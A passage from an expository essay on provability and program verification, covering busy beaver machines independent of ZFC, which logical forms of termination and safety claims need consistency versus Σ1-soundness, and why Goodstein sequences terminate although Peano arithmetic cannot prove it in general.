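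The older results are less certain than the table may suggest. The 7,910-state machine tests a combinatorial statement rather than searching directly for contradictions in ZFC. Harvey Friedman says this statement is unprovable even in a theory stronger than ZFC, but BusyBeaverWiki notes that he has not published a proof. According to Aaronson's *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*, O'Rear's 748-state result had no careful write-up until Riebel's bachelor's thesis. In notes by Ligocki and House, Shawn Ligocki finds the results down to 432 states believable but warns that all of them could have small bugs because the implementations are very technical. The Rocq proofs for the last three machines are therefore an improvement over the earlier results.

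The machines can be so small partly because they don't have to search through proofs in ZFC itself. O'Rear's and Wade's machines search through proofs in a weaker theory, which lacks the axiom of choice and the axiom of regularity (which rules out, among other things, sets that contain themselves). Matthew House, the other contributor to the notes, explains why a contradiction in ZFC would still make them halt. Within the weaker theory, one can define a restricted collection of sets that satisfies regularity, and within that a further collection, Gödel's constructible sets, that also satisfies choice. If you rewrite each sentence of a ZFC proof to refer only to the constructible sets, every axiom becomes a theorem of the weaker theory, so a proof of a contradiction in ZFC becomes one in the weaker theory. Glazer's 230-state machine uses an even more compact theory. TheHigherGeometer (2026),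 who posts about mathematics under that name, remarks that it seems to have only one axiom schema, a pattern that generates infinitely many axioms.

These machines also limit what ZFC can prove about the busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is the longest run of any halting machine with n states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape. Suppose ZFC is consistent and proves that BB(215) = b for some particular number b. Then Reshetnikov's machine is still running after b steps, and ZFC can prove this by writing out the steps. A 215-state machine that runs for more than BB(215) steps never halts, so ZFC would prove that this machine runs forever, and therefore that ZFC is consistent, which is impossible. When the record was 748 states, Harvey Friedman stated the general result in a comment on Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier*. ZFC does not prove "BB(n) = m" for any m and any n ≥ 748. With the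 current record, this holds for any n ≥ 215.

The first value that set theory cannot settle is somewhere from BB(6) to BB(215), but nobody knows where. The lower bound holds because people have proved the value of BB(5) in Rocq by methods that are also available in set theory. Aaronson has conjectured that the first unsettled value comes no later than BB(20) for set theory and no later than BB(10) for PA.

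A still smaller machine, with 192 states, appeared on November 16, 2026. It halts if and only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), the user svennik-alt-account found it with OpenAI's model 6 Astra. The model also produced the main idea of a new proof that New Foundations is no stronger than a well-understood theory, and Claude Fable 5.2 turned the idea into Lean code. ZFC proves that well-understood theory consistent, so ZFC can also prove that the 192-state machine never halts, though PA cannot.

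If ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the axiom "Reshetnikov's 215-state machine halts". The enlarged theory then proves a false halting claim about a machine whose rules would fit on a few pages.

### Proving any output one likes

A consistent theory can also be wrong about what a program prints. Let E be a program that, like GÖDEL, has access to its own code. E searches for a proof in PA of any sentence of the form "E does not print exactly the list L", where L is a finite list of one or more numbers. If it finds one, E prints L and stops.

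Suppose E found such a proof for the list 3, 1, 4. It would then print 3, 1, 4 and stop, and PA could prove from the finished run that E prints exactly that list. But the proof E found is a PA proof that E does not print exactly that list, so PA would be inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, E never finds such a proof for any list, so it searches forever and prints nothing.

But this means PA has no proof of "E does not print exactly L" for any list L. We can therefore choose any list L, add the axiom "E prints exactly L" to PA, and get a consistent theory that also proves that E halts. One such theory proves that E prints 3, 1, 4, and another proves that E prints the text of *Hamlet*, with each letter replaced by a number.

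The set theorist Hugh Woodin proved a stronger theorem of this kind, now called the universal algorithm. A version appears in *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm* (2018), by Joel David Hamkins. Let T be any consistent theory that extends PA and whose axioms a computer can list. Then there is a program with the following properties:

- PA proves that the program prints only finitely many numbers.
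- If T is true of the standard natural numbers, the program really prints nothing, and for every finite list there is a model of T in which it prints exactly that list.
- If the program prints a list in some model of T, then for any longer list that begins the same way, there is a larger model in which it prints exactly the longer list. The larger model keeps all the old elements and adds new ones only above them.

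The third property goes beyond what E can do. If the program prints 3, 1, 4 in one model, it goes on to print 1, 5 in some taller model and 2, 2 in another.

Woodin's program does this in stages. At each stage it looks for a proof that it will *not* extend its list in some particular way, and if it finds one, it extends the list in that way. The proof may use only a limited part of T, given by a number k, which must decrease with each successful stage. Since k can't decrease forever, the list is finite. Hamkins shows that k is nonstandard at every successful stage. A real computer handles only standard numbers, so no stage succeeds when the program runs on one.

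Hamkins and Woodin proved a counterpart for set theory in *The universal finite set* (2017), with a single definition in place of the program. The set it defines is empty in the most natural models of ZFC, but in other models it can contain any sets one chooses.

### Why false halting claims escape testing

Suppose an engineer has a proof in PA′ that P halts and wants to test the claim. Running P won't settle it, because the claim sets no limit on how long P can run before halting. Testing other programs won't help either, because PA′ is consistent and so proves no false sentence that a finite computation can check. The result of every test that finishes will therefore agree with PA′.

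The engineer could also look for a contradiction in PA′ itself. That search never succeeds, since there is no contradiction to find.

Reading the axioms may help in this case, because "PA is inconsistent" looks suspicious, but an equivalent axiom can look harmless. "This 215-state machine halts" doesn't mention proofs or contradictions, and the axiom doesn't have to be about a program. BusyBeaverWiki describes a polynomial equation, constructed by Merlin Carl and Boris Moroz in 2012, that has a solution if and only if a close relative of ZFC is inconsistent. Adding the axiom "this equation has a solution" to ZFC would have the same effect as adding "ZFC is inconsistent", and nobody could tell by looking at the equation that it has no solution.

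The engineer can show that the claim is false by proving, in another theory they trust, that P never halts. ZFC proves this. A consistent theory with enough arithmetic is never wrong when it proves that a program runs forever, so if two such theories disagree about whether a program halts, the one that proves it runs forever is right. The engineer therefore only has to believe that ZFC is consistent, not that it is true or even Σ1-sound.

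No single trusted theory can refute every false halting claim, however. An engineer who trusts nothing stronger than ZFC cannot show that ZFC plus "Reshetnikov's machine halts" proves a false claim, because ZFC cannot prove that the machine runs forever. Proving that takes a stronger theory, such as ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal, which the engineer would also have to trust.

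## Which termination and safety claims need Σ1-soundness, and which need less or more?

If a theory proves that a program never does something bad, the theory only has to be consistent for the claim to be true. If it proves that the program eventually does something good, such as stopping, the theory generally has to be Σ1-sound, and a few claims about eventual behavior require more than that. The requirement depends on the logical form of the claim, so a reader can determine it from the theorem's statement without reading the proof.

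### Safety claims need only consistency

The least demanding claim is that a program halts on a given input within 10,000 steps. A computer can check this by running the program for up to 10,000 steps. A consistent theory that contains R, the weak arithmetic of particular sums and products, proves no false sentence of this kind.

A safety claim covers infinitely many steps. Suppose a program controls an elevator, and a theory T containing R proves that the program never opens the doors between floors. Write B(t) for "after t steps, the doors are open between floors". T has then proved the Π1 sentence ∀t ¬B(t). If this is false, the doors open between floors at some particular step, say step 5,120, and the following happens:

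1. B(5,120) is a true checkable sentence, so R proves it by writing out the first 5,120 steps of the run.
2. T contains R, so T also proves B(5,120).
3. T proves ∀t ¬B(t), and therefore ¬B(5,120).
4. T proves a sentence and its negation, so T is inconsistent.

A consistent T therefore cannot prove a false safety claim. The same argument works if the claim covers many inputs, except that the counterexample is then an input and a step count. It also works for every other Π1 sentence, and Avigad used the special case in which the bad event is halting. Conversely, an inconsistent theory proves every safety claim, including the false ones. So a theory that contains R is consistent exactly when every Π1 sentence it proves is true.

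A theory that proves false halting claims can still be completely reliable about safety. One example is PA′, which is Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. PA′ is itself consistent, so every safety claim it proves is true.

The false axiom gives PA′ no new safety theorems. Suppose PA′ proved a safety claim S that PA does not prove. Then PA plus "not S" would be consistent, and we could argue inside it as follows. PA′ proves S from the assumption that PA is inconsistent, so S would hold if PA were inconsistent. But S fails, so PA is consistent. Some finite run therefore violates S, and PA proves "not S" by writing out that run. Since PA is consistent and already proves "not S", PA plus "not S" is also consistent. PA plus "not S" would thus prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent theory of this kind.

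Partial correctness is also a Π1 claim if a computer can check whether an output is right. *Execution Time Program Verification With Tight Bounds* (2022) traces partial correctness to a logic that Tony Hoare published in 1969. In that logic, {P} Q {R} means that if P is true before program Q runs, then R is true when Q ends. A program that runs forever satisfies this condition because it never ends with a wrong answer.

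### Time bounds

The claim "on every input n, the program halts within 10n² + 5 steps" is also Π1, because a computer can test it for any particular n by running the program for that many steps. The claim implies the Π2 sentence that the program halts on every input. A termination theorem that includes such a bound is therefore trustworthy even if the theory that proves it is only consistent.

The bound must have a value for every n. This is obvious for 10n² + 5, and nearly as obvious for every primitive recursive function. A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before the loop begins. Such a program always stops, so the function always has a value. Powers, factorials and towers of powers are all primitive recursive.

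Now suppose that f is a function computed by some arbitrary program. There are two ways to write the time bound:

- For all n and y, if f(n) = y, then the program halts on n within y steps.
- For every n there is a y such that f(n) = y and the program halts on n within y steps.

The version that begins "for all n and y" is Π1, but it does not always imply termination. If f(n) is the number of steps the program takes on n, the sentence is true of every program, because f(n) has no value when the program runs forever. The version with "there is a y" does imply termination, but it is Π2. Proving it requires proving that f(n) always has a value, which is also a termination claim, so the theory still has to be Σ1-sound.

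If f has a value for every n, the two versions are equivalent. A reader who knows this from a source other than T can use the Π1 version and needs only T's consistency.

The choice of language can hide this. *Program Synthesis is Σ⁰₃-Complete* (2024) points out that a language without symbols for primitive recursive functions needs an extra "there is" to express them, which changes the classification. The language of PA has symbols only for basic operations such as addition and multiplication, so even "within 2ⁿ steps" can look like a Π2 claim. The extra quantifier is harmless because 2ⁿ exists for every n.

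A termination proof that states no time bound can still imply one. *Reverse Mathematical Bounds for the Termination Theorem* (2015) recalls a theorem that Charles Parsons published in 1970. If arithmetic has induction only for Σ1 formulas, the functions it can prove to be defined on every input are exactly the primitive recursive ones. When this weak theory proves that a program halts on every input, it also proves that the program's step count is defined on every input, so the program has a primitive recursive time bound. Stronger theories also prove termination for some programs that have no primitive recursive time bound.

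### Termination, correct answers and eventual replies

The claim "the program halts on every input", with no bound on running time, is Π2. A theory proves only true claims of this form exactly when it is Σ1-sound. Several other claims that engineers care about are also Π2.

Total correctness combines partial correctness with termination, so it means that the program always halts and gives a right answer. *Program Synthesis is Σ⁰₃-Complete* classifies it as Π2-complete. This means that it has Π2 form and that a computer can translate every other Π2 question into a question of this kind, so no simpler form is available in general. (The paper calls the task "standard safety verification", though the termination half is not a safety claim in the usual sense.)

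A typical compiler correctness theorem states that whenever a source program halts with some output, the compiled program halts with the same output. This is again Π2, because for every halting run of the source program there must exist a matching run of the compiled program.

"Every request is eventually answered" means that for every step at which a request arrives, there is a later step at which the program answers it. In the remote kill-switch for AI hardware, for example, the operator's signal is the request and the shutdown is the answer.

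Σ1-soundness is also necessary for this whole class of claims. Suppose T proves that program e halts, but e actually runs forever. Consider a server that receives one request at the start, runs e, and replies when e halts. T proves that the server answers every request, but the server never replies.

### Safety and liveness

Programmers usually classify such claims as safety or liveness properties, terms that Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977. Informally, a safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property states that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider made this precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985) by defining a property as a set of executions. An execution is an infinite sequence of states, and if the program stops, its last state repeats forever.

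A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. For example, if elevator doors must never open between floors, nothing the program does after they open there can undo the violation. Partial correctness is a safety property, and so is mutual exclusion, which forbids two processes from using the same resource at once.

A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies it. Termination is one, because a billion steps without stopping don't rule out stopping at the next step. Guaranteed service, the claim that every request gets an answer, is another.

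Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of one of each. The safety property S is the set of executions in which every finite beginning has a continuation in P. The liveness property L is the set of executions that are in P or outside S. An execution in both S and L must be in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If the beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L. When P is total correctness, S is partial correctness and L is termination.

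A safety proof typically uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof uses a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever, like the second number in Euclid's method.

Safety claims are usually Π1, and liveness claims about every input are usually Π2. There are exceptions because Alpern and Schneider's definitions of safety and liveness don't require that a computer be able to recognize the bad event or the good one.

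For example, consider a gatekeeper that must never approve a program that runs forever. This is a safety property, since a wrong approval happens at a definite step and can't be undone. But a computer monitoring the gatekeeper can't always detect a wrong approval, because that would require determining that the approved program never halts. The claim "every program that the gatekeeper approves halts" is Π2. A theory that is consistent but not Σ1-sound could prove this claim about a gatekeeper that approves P, the program that searches PA for a contradiction and never stops.

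Some liveness properties also go beyond Π2. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples requires that if a condition A holds at the start, then from some point on another condition B always holds. A thermostat that must eventually settle at the right temperature and stay there has a requirement of this kind. "There is a step such that the temperature is right at every later step" is a Σ2 sentence, and Σ1-soundness doesn't guarantee that it is true, even if it is proved.

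### Riemann, twin primes and Collatz

The same classification applies to famous conjectures in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is Π1.

The Riemann hypothesis doesn't look like a statement about whole numbers. It states that the zeros of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, all lie at the negative even integers or have real part 1/2. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* uses an equivalent statement, which it credits to Jeffrey Lagarias: for every whole number n ≥ 1,

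(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/δ(n) − n²/2)² < 36n³

δ(n) is the product, over each positive integer m below n, of the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to m. For n = 5 these multiples are 1, 2, 6 and 12, so δ(5) = 144. The sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/144 is about 5.55, and subtracting 12.5 and squaring gives about 48, far below 36 · 125 = 4,500.

A computer can do this calculation for any n, so the hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence. Yedidia and Aaronson built a 5,372-state machine that halts if and only if the inequality fails for some n. According to *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), 744 states are enough to encode the hypothesis.

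In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. The hypothesis is equivalent to Lagarias' inequality, which has Π1 form. Anyone who accepts this equivalence, which is ordinary mathematics, can conclude that the hypothesis is true if they also accept that the theory behind Lean is consistent and proves the hypothesis. They don't have to believe that the theory is Σ1-sound.

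The twin prime conjecture states that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino write it in Lean as follows: for every a there is a b such that, for every c and d, neither a + b nor a + b + 2 equals (c + 2)(d + 2). This means that neither a + b nor a + b + 2 is a product of two numbers greater than 1. The quantifiers over c and d do not add a third layer, because c and d only need to range over numbers smaller than a + b + 2, so a computer can check that part for any given a and b. The conjecture is therefore a Π2 sentence, with the form "for every a there is a b".

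Bresolin and Mamino ask whether a mathematician who accepts that Lean is consistent should also believe the twin prime conjecture if Lean proves it. Consistency alone wouldn't justify this. They note that a proof in ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent "would hardly be persuasive". The mathematician needs Σ1-soundness. If a Σ1-sound theory proves the conjecture, then for every a, a program that searches for the next pair of twin primes above a will find one.

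The Collatz conjecture states that the halving-and-tripling program reaches 1 from every starting number. This claims termination on all inputs, so it is Π2. As Paulson (2026) recounts in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, the conjecture is nearly a century old, and extensive testing has found no counterexample. He was writing about a Lean "disproof" from July 2026 that exploited a bug in the kernel.

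A related conjecture by Paul Erdős is simpler in form. It states that for every n > 8, 2ⁿ written in base 3 contains at least one digit 2. A computer can check any particular n, so this is a Π1 sentence. *On the hardness of knowing busy beaver values BB(15) and BB(5, 4)* (2021) gives a 15-state machine that halts if and only if Erdős' conjecture is false. A direct search for a counterexample to Collatz does not give such a machine, because it could run forever on a starting number whose sequence keeps climbing, without ever confirming that the sequence will not come down.

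### When Σ1-soundness is not enough

The negation of the Collatz conjecture, "there is a starting number from which the program never reaches 1", is a Σ2 sentence, and a Σ1-sound theory can prove false Σ2 sentences. One example is the Σ1-sound but ω-inconsistent theory that adds the false axiom "e fails to halt on some input" to PA. Suppose the Collatz program halts on every input, but PA cannot prove this even with all true Π1 sentences as extra axioms. Then PA plus "Collatz is false" is Σ1-sound but disproves a true conjecture.

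The theory would have to be Σ2-sound, meaning that every Σ2 sentence it proves is true. ω-consistency is enough, since it rules out false theorems like the one about e.

A more specific disproof of Collatz would require less soundness. If the proof names the starting number, the claim "from this number, the program never reaches 1" is Π1, and consistency suffices. The claim "some starting number leads into a loop that doesn't contain 1" is Σ1, because a computer can check a given loop, so Σ1-soundness suffices. If the proof writes out the loop, the reader can check it without trusting the theory.

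A randomized program that tosses a fair coin until it lands heads could in principle run forever, but it stops with probability 1. If a program's only choices are random, the claim that it stops with probability 1 is Π2 even on a single input: for every m there is a k such that the program stops within k steps with probability at least 1 − 1/m. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) proves that deciding such claims is Π2-complete and is no harder for all inputs than for one, whereas for ordinary programs termination on all inputs is harder. If a Σ1-sound theory proves that such a program stops with probability 1, then it does.

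Engineers may also want the average running time to be finite, which doesn't follow from stopping with probability 1. For example, a random walk that moves up or down with equal probability until it reaches zero stops with probability 1, but its average running time is infinite (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana 2023, *Positive Almost-Sure Termination*). A finite average running time means that there is a number c which the average never exceeds, however many steps are counted. This is a Σ2 claim, so Σ1-soundness is not enough.

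### Choices and fair schedules

Some programs leave choices open. When several processes share a processor, for instance, a scheduler decides which one runs next, and a termination proof has to cover every possible schedule. The possible runs form a tree that branches wherever there is a choice.

If a program has only finitely many options at each step, the claim that every run halts on a given input is Σ1, like an ordinary halting claim. This follows from König's lemma, which says that a tree with infinitely many nodes has an infinite branch if each node has only finitely many children. The branch starts at the root and repeatedly moves to a child with infinitely many nodes below it, and at least one such child always exists. The program's possible runs form a tree of this kind. If every run halts, the tree has no infinite branch, so it is finite, and there is some number k of steps after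 which every run has halted. A computer can check any given k because there are only finitely many runs to check. The claim that every run halts on all inputs is Π2. The same reasoning covers a server whose requests arrive from outside, if only finitely many kinds of request can arrive at each step.

König's lemma does not apply if a step has infinitely many options. For example, a program might set x to any whole number and then count down to 0. Every run halts, but there is no k such that all runs halt within k steps. In general, the termination claim is then that for every infinite sequence of choices, there is a step at which the program halts. This is a Π¹₁ sentence, where the upper 1 means that "for every" ranges over infinite sequences of numbers, not just over numbers. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana credit Ashok Chandra (1978) and Krzysztof Apt and Gordon Plotkin (1986) with proving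 that termination with unbounded choices is Π¹₁-complete. So no sentence about numbers alone can express such termination in general, however many quantifiers it has.

Fair scheduling causes the same difficulty even when there are only two options at each step. Suppose one process keeps adding 1 to x until a second process raises a flag, after which the program counts x down to 0. The program runs forever if the scheduler never gives the second process a turn. Fairness rules this out by requiring that every process get a turn again and again. The program then always halts, but x can grow to any size before the flag goes up. Fair scheduling can thus simulate a choice among infinitely many numbers, and termination under fair scheduling is also a Π¹₁ claim. David Harel showed in 1986 how to systematically convert termination under fair scheduling into ordinary termination with unbounded choices.

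*Fairness for Infinite-State Systems* (2015) notes that engineers often need fairness to verify that parts of the Windows kernel that acquire and release resources keep making progress.

A theory can prove a false Π¹₁ claim even if every arithmetical sentence it proves is true. For example, some programs with unbounded choices can run forever, but only on sequences of choices that no formula of arithmetic can define. Suppose we add the false axiom that such a program always halts to a theory that guarantees the existence only of definable sequences. All the axioms are true in the structure consisting of the standard natural numbers and the definable sequences, because this structure omits the sequences on which the program runs forever. Every arithmetical sentence the theory proves is therefore true, including every ordinary halting claim.

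Claims about randomized programs that also leave choices to a scheduler can be at the same level. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana prove that, for these programs, "the average running time is finite under every scheduler" is Π¹₁-complete. If a single bound on the average running time has to hold for all schedulers, the claim drops to Σ2.

### The claims side by side

For each kind of claim, the table gives the condition that guarantees that every such claim a theory proves is true. A theory that fails the condition may still prove many true claims of that kind.

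| Claim | Logical form | The theory must be | If the claim is false, does some finite run always show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts on one input within 10,000 steps | checkable | consistent | yes |
| Never enters a recognizable bad state | Π1 | consistent | yes |
| Any output is right (partial correctness) | Π1 | consistent | yes |
| Halts on every n within f(n) steps, with f known to have a value for every n | Π1 | consistent | yes |
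| Goldbach's conjecture; the Riemann hypothesis | Π1 | consistent | yes |
| Halts on one input | Σ1 | Σ1-sound | no |
| Halts on every input; total correctness | Π2 | Σ1-sound | no |
| Every request is eventually answered | Π2 | Σ1-sound | no |
| Twin prime conjecture; Collatz conjecture | Π2 | Σ1-sound | no |
| Some starting number never reaches 1 | Σ2 | Σ2-sound | no |
| Eventually settles and stays settled, from one start | Σ2 | Σ2-sound | no |
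| Finite average running time on one input, with random choices only | Σ2 | Σ2-sound | no |
| Halts under every fair schedule | Π¹₁ | Π¹₁-sound | no |

Testing can still be useful where the last column has "No". If a program returns to an earlier state, with the same memory contents and at the same place in its code, it will repeat itself forever, so that finite run refutes the claim that it halts. But a program can also run forever without repeating a state, as P does.

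### Asking for a bound

It is good practice to include an explicit bound when asking an AI prover to show that a program halts, for example "halts on every list of n items within 10n² + 5 steps". A proof then guarantees the claim as long as the theory is consistent, and if the claim is false, a test on the right input will expose it.

Stating an explicit bound makes other claims easier to trust too. "The hardware stops within 200 steps of the operator's signal" is a safety claim, whereas "the hardware eventually stops" is not. For a randomized program, "the average running time is at most 50 steps" is Π1, but "the average running time is finite" is Σ2. If a gatekeeper approves only programs with a stated time limit, a computer can recognize any violation of its specification.

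Bounds also simplify termination claims under fair scheduling. *Finitary fairness* proposes the stricter assumption that there is some limit on how long a process waits for its turn, though nobody has to know the limit. For each possible limit there are finitely many options at every step, so König's lemma applies again. The claim becomes "for every waiting limit there is a number of steps by which all runs have halted", which is Π2 instead of Π¹₁. The proofs are also simpler, because ordinary induction over the natural numbers is enough. If the engineer knows the limit and states the number of steps, a computer can check the claim for any given input.

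Asking for a bound would also have exposed the problem with PA′. PA′ proves no particular bound for P, so an AI prover working in PA′ could never supply one.

Finding a bound can be much harder than proving termination, and some programs that halt on every input have no bound simple enough to be useful. The person asking also has to check how the prover states the bound. "Within as many steps as the program takes" adds nothing to the claim that the program halts, and a bound given by a complicated program may be no more useful. Even an ordinary number can be too large to help, because a program that provably halts within 10¹⁰⁰ steps may still run for longer than anyone can wait.

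## How long can a program run after it has been proved to halt?

There is no general limit. A true halting theorem implies only that the number of steps is finite. In June 2025, a busy beaver hunter known as mxdys found a six-state Turing machine that halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) explains the notation. A tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below it, has a value with far more digits than the universe has atoms. The number 2↑↑↑5 is another tower of twos, whose height is that value.

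Nobody ran the machine to the end. Simulating machines of this kind takes software that proves general rules about how the tape changes and applies them instead of single steps, according to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*. Proof assistants can check such reasoning. Days before, mxdys had announced another six-state machine, which runs for more steps than an exponential tower of ten million tens. That bound came with a correctness proof in Coq (now called Rocq), according to *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* (Aaronson, 2025).

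### Goodstein sequences

A program can also finish quickly on one input and take impractically long on the next. The best-known example is a procedure Reuben Goodstein published in 1944. It writes a number as a sum of powers of 2, then does the same to the exponents, and to their exponents, until nothing larger than 2 appears. For example, 266 = 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2. It then changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1. It writes the result in base 3 in the same way, changes every 3 to a 4, subtracts 1, and continues until the result is 0.

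If the starting number is 3, which is 2 + 1 in base 2, changing the base to 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. Changing the base to 4 and subtracting 1 gives 4 − 1 = 3. Since 3 is less than 4, further base changes have no effect, and the number falls by 1 at each step. The whole sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

The sequence from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109, 139. Kirby and Paris (1982), in *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic*, state that it first reaches 0 after 3 · 2^402,653,211 − 3 steps, a number with more than 121 million digits. These are some of its early terms (the last column is for the termination proof below):

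| Base | Term | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 11 | 253 | 2·11² + 11 | ω²·2 + ω |
| 12 | 299 | 2·12² + 11 | ω²·2 + 11 |
| 23 | 1,058 | 2·23² | ω²·2 |
| 24 | 1,151 | 24² + 23·24 + 23 | ω² + ω·23 + 23 |

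Each step takes 1 from the last digit and adds 1 to the base. When the last digit is 0, as at base 11, the subtraction breaks up a copy of the base, which leaves 11 ones at base 12. Removing those takes 11 more steps, which brings the base to 23. So removing one copy of the base roughly doubles the base. At base 24 the subtraction breaks up one of the two squares, which leaves 23 copies of the base and 23 ones, and they are not all gone until base 402,653,183. The other square then breaks into 402,653,183 copies of the base and as many ones, and removing each copy roughly doubles the base again.

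The terms rise for the first quarter of the run, stay level for the second quarter, and fall by 1 at a time for the rest. Even the largest term fits in about 50 megabytes, so a computer would have enough memory for the run. But at a billion terms per second, it would need more than 10^121,210,685 seconds to finish.

### Why every Goodstein sequence ends

The proof uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2 and so on is ω. Then come ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2, and much later ω² and ω^ω.

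In the last column of the table, ω replaces the base in every term. Changing the base from 5 to 6 then leaves the ordinal the same, because ω stands for both. Subtracting 1 always makes the ordinal smaller. Rathjen (2014) points out in *Goodstein's theorem revisited* that ordinals written this way are compared in the same way as numbers in an ordinary base, starting with the highest power. So the ordinal in the last column falls at every step until the sequence reaches 0.

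Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, but one that starts at ω or above can be as long as you like. From ω, the first step down lands on some natural number, perhaps 5 or perhaps a trillion, and that number is the most steps that can remain. From ω·2, a sequence can first step down to ω plus some number, count that number down to reach ω, and then step to any natural number.

This argument doesn't give the number of steps. Goodstein's original theorem allows the base to rise by any amount at each step, say from 2 to a million and then to a trillion. The faster the base rises, the longer the sequence can last, so a proof that covers all of these versions cannot contain a bound for any one of them.

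### Each case, but not all of them

Peano arithmetic (PA) proves for each individual starting number that its Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Kirby and Paris showed that PA cannot prove the general statement that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0.

Sladek (2007), in *The Termite and the Tower*, describes two ways to prove a single case. One is to write out the whole sequence, since a finished run is a proof. For 4 this takes more than 10^121,210,694 lines. The other, which is far shorter, is to carry out the ordinal argument inside PA only for ordinals up to the one where the sequence starts. Gerhard Gentzen had shown that PA can justify such an argument for any fixed tower of ω's, such as ω^ω or ω^(ω^ω), but not for all of them together. The first ordinal above all these towers is called ε₀.

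Higher towers need induction for more complicated formulas. A single proof is finite, so it uses induction only for formulas up to some level of complexity, and there are always towers it doesn't reach.

Kirby and Paris used nonstandard models for their result. Rathjen gives a more elementary argument, which reduces the general statement to PA's own consistency:

1. Gentzen assigned each proof in PA an ordinal below ε₀. He also gave a procedure that turns any proof of a contradiction into another proof of a contradiction with a smaller ordinal.
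2. If PA were inconsistent, repeating this procedure would therefore produce an infinite falling sequence of ordinals below ε₀.
3. By adding extra steps, one can slow this descent down until some Goodstein sequence stays above it at every step. That Goodstein sequence would never reach 0.
4. So if every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, PA is consistent.

PA can carry out this reasoning. If it also proved that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

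Goodstein nearly published a result like this in 1944. His first draft claimed that the theorem was unprovable in number theory. The referee, Paul Bernays, objected that Goodstein's version was about arbitrary sequences and so could not even be stated in number theory. Goodstein deleted the claim, though Rathjen thinks a small change would have let him keep it.

### Ceilings on running time

Avigad defines a function as provably total in a theory if some program computes it and the theory proves that this program halts on every input. The running time of such a program is also a provably total function. How fast these functions can grow therefore limits how slow a program can be if the theory proves that it always halts.

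Logicians measure this running time with a sequence of functions that grow faster and faster. In Caicedo (2007), *Goodstein's function*, the sequence starts with f₀(n) = n + 1, and each later function applies the one before it n times, starting from n. This gives f₁(n) = 2n and f₂(n) = n·2ⁿ, while f₃(n) is larger than a tower of n twos.

Arithmetic with induction only for Σ1 formulas can prove that each of these functions always has a value. To get from f₂ to f₃, for example, we prove by induction on i that starting from n and applying f₂ i times gives a value. This statement is Σ1, so the induction is allowed, and the same argument works for every later function.

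The next function, f_ω(n) = fₙ(n), goes through the whole sequence as n increases. Proving that f_ω(n) always has a value requires an induction on k for the Π2 statement "fₖ has a value for every n", which the theory with induction only for Σ1 formulas doesn't allow. No other proof in that theory works either, because by Parsons' theorem its provably total functions are exactly the primitive recursive ones, and f_ω eventually exceeds all of those. It grows about as fast as Ackermann's function, which *Unprovability results involving braids* (2007) gives as the standard example of a function beyond this theory.

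PA has induction for every formula of arithmetic, so it can prove that much faster-growing functions are total. The functions continue with f_(ω+1), which applies f_ω n times, and later with f_(ω²), f_(ω^ω) and so on, one for each ordinal below ε₀. Caicedo cites a theorem of Stanley Wainer that every function provably total in PA eventually stays below one of these. The running time of the Goodstein program does not eventually stay below any of them, which also shows that PA cannot prove that the program always halts.

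Caicedo also found an exact formula for the number of terms in a Goodstein sequence. For the sequence starting at 4, the formula is f₃(3) − 2. To compute f₃(3), we apply f₂ three times starting from 3, which gives 24, then 402,653,184, then 3 · 2^402,653,211. The sequence therefore has 3 · 2^402,653,211 − 2 terms. A simpler version of the process, which changes the base but not the exponents, also always ends. Caicedo's results imply that induction for Σ2 formulas is enough to prove this, but induction for Σ1 formulas is not.

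These ceilings apply only for all but finitely many inputs, so they don't limit the running time on any particular input. For example, even the weak theory R proves that the six-state machine halts.

### Why stronger theories allow slower programs

For every Σ1-sound theory T, a variant M of Avigad's function s eventually exceeds the running time of every program that T proves to halt on every input. With the proofs in T numbered as before, let M(x) be 1 more than the longest running time on input x among the programs that proofs 0 to x show to halt on every input. If proof 500 shows that a program always halts, then M(x) exceeds that program's running time on input x for every x ≥ 500.

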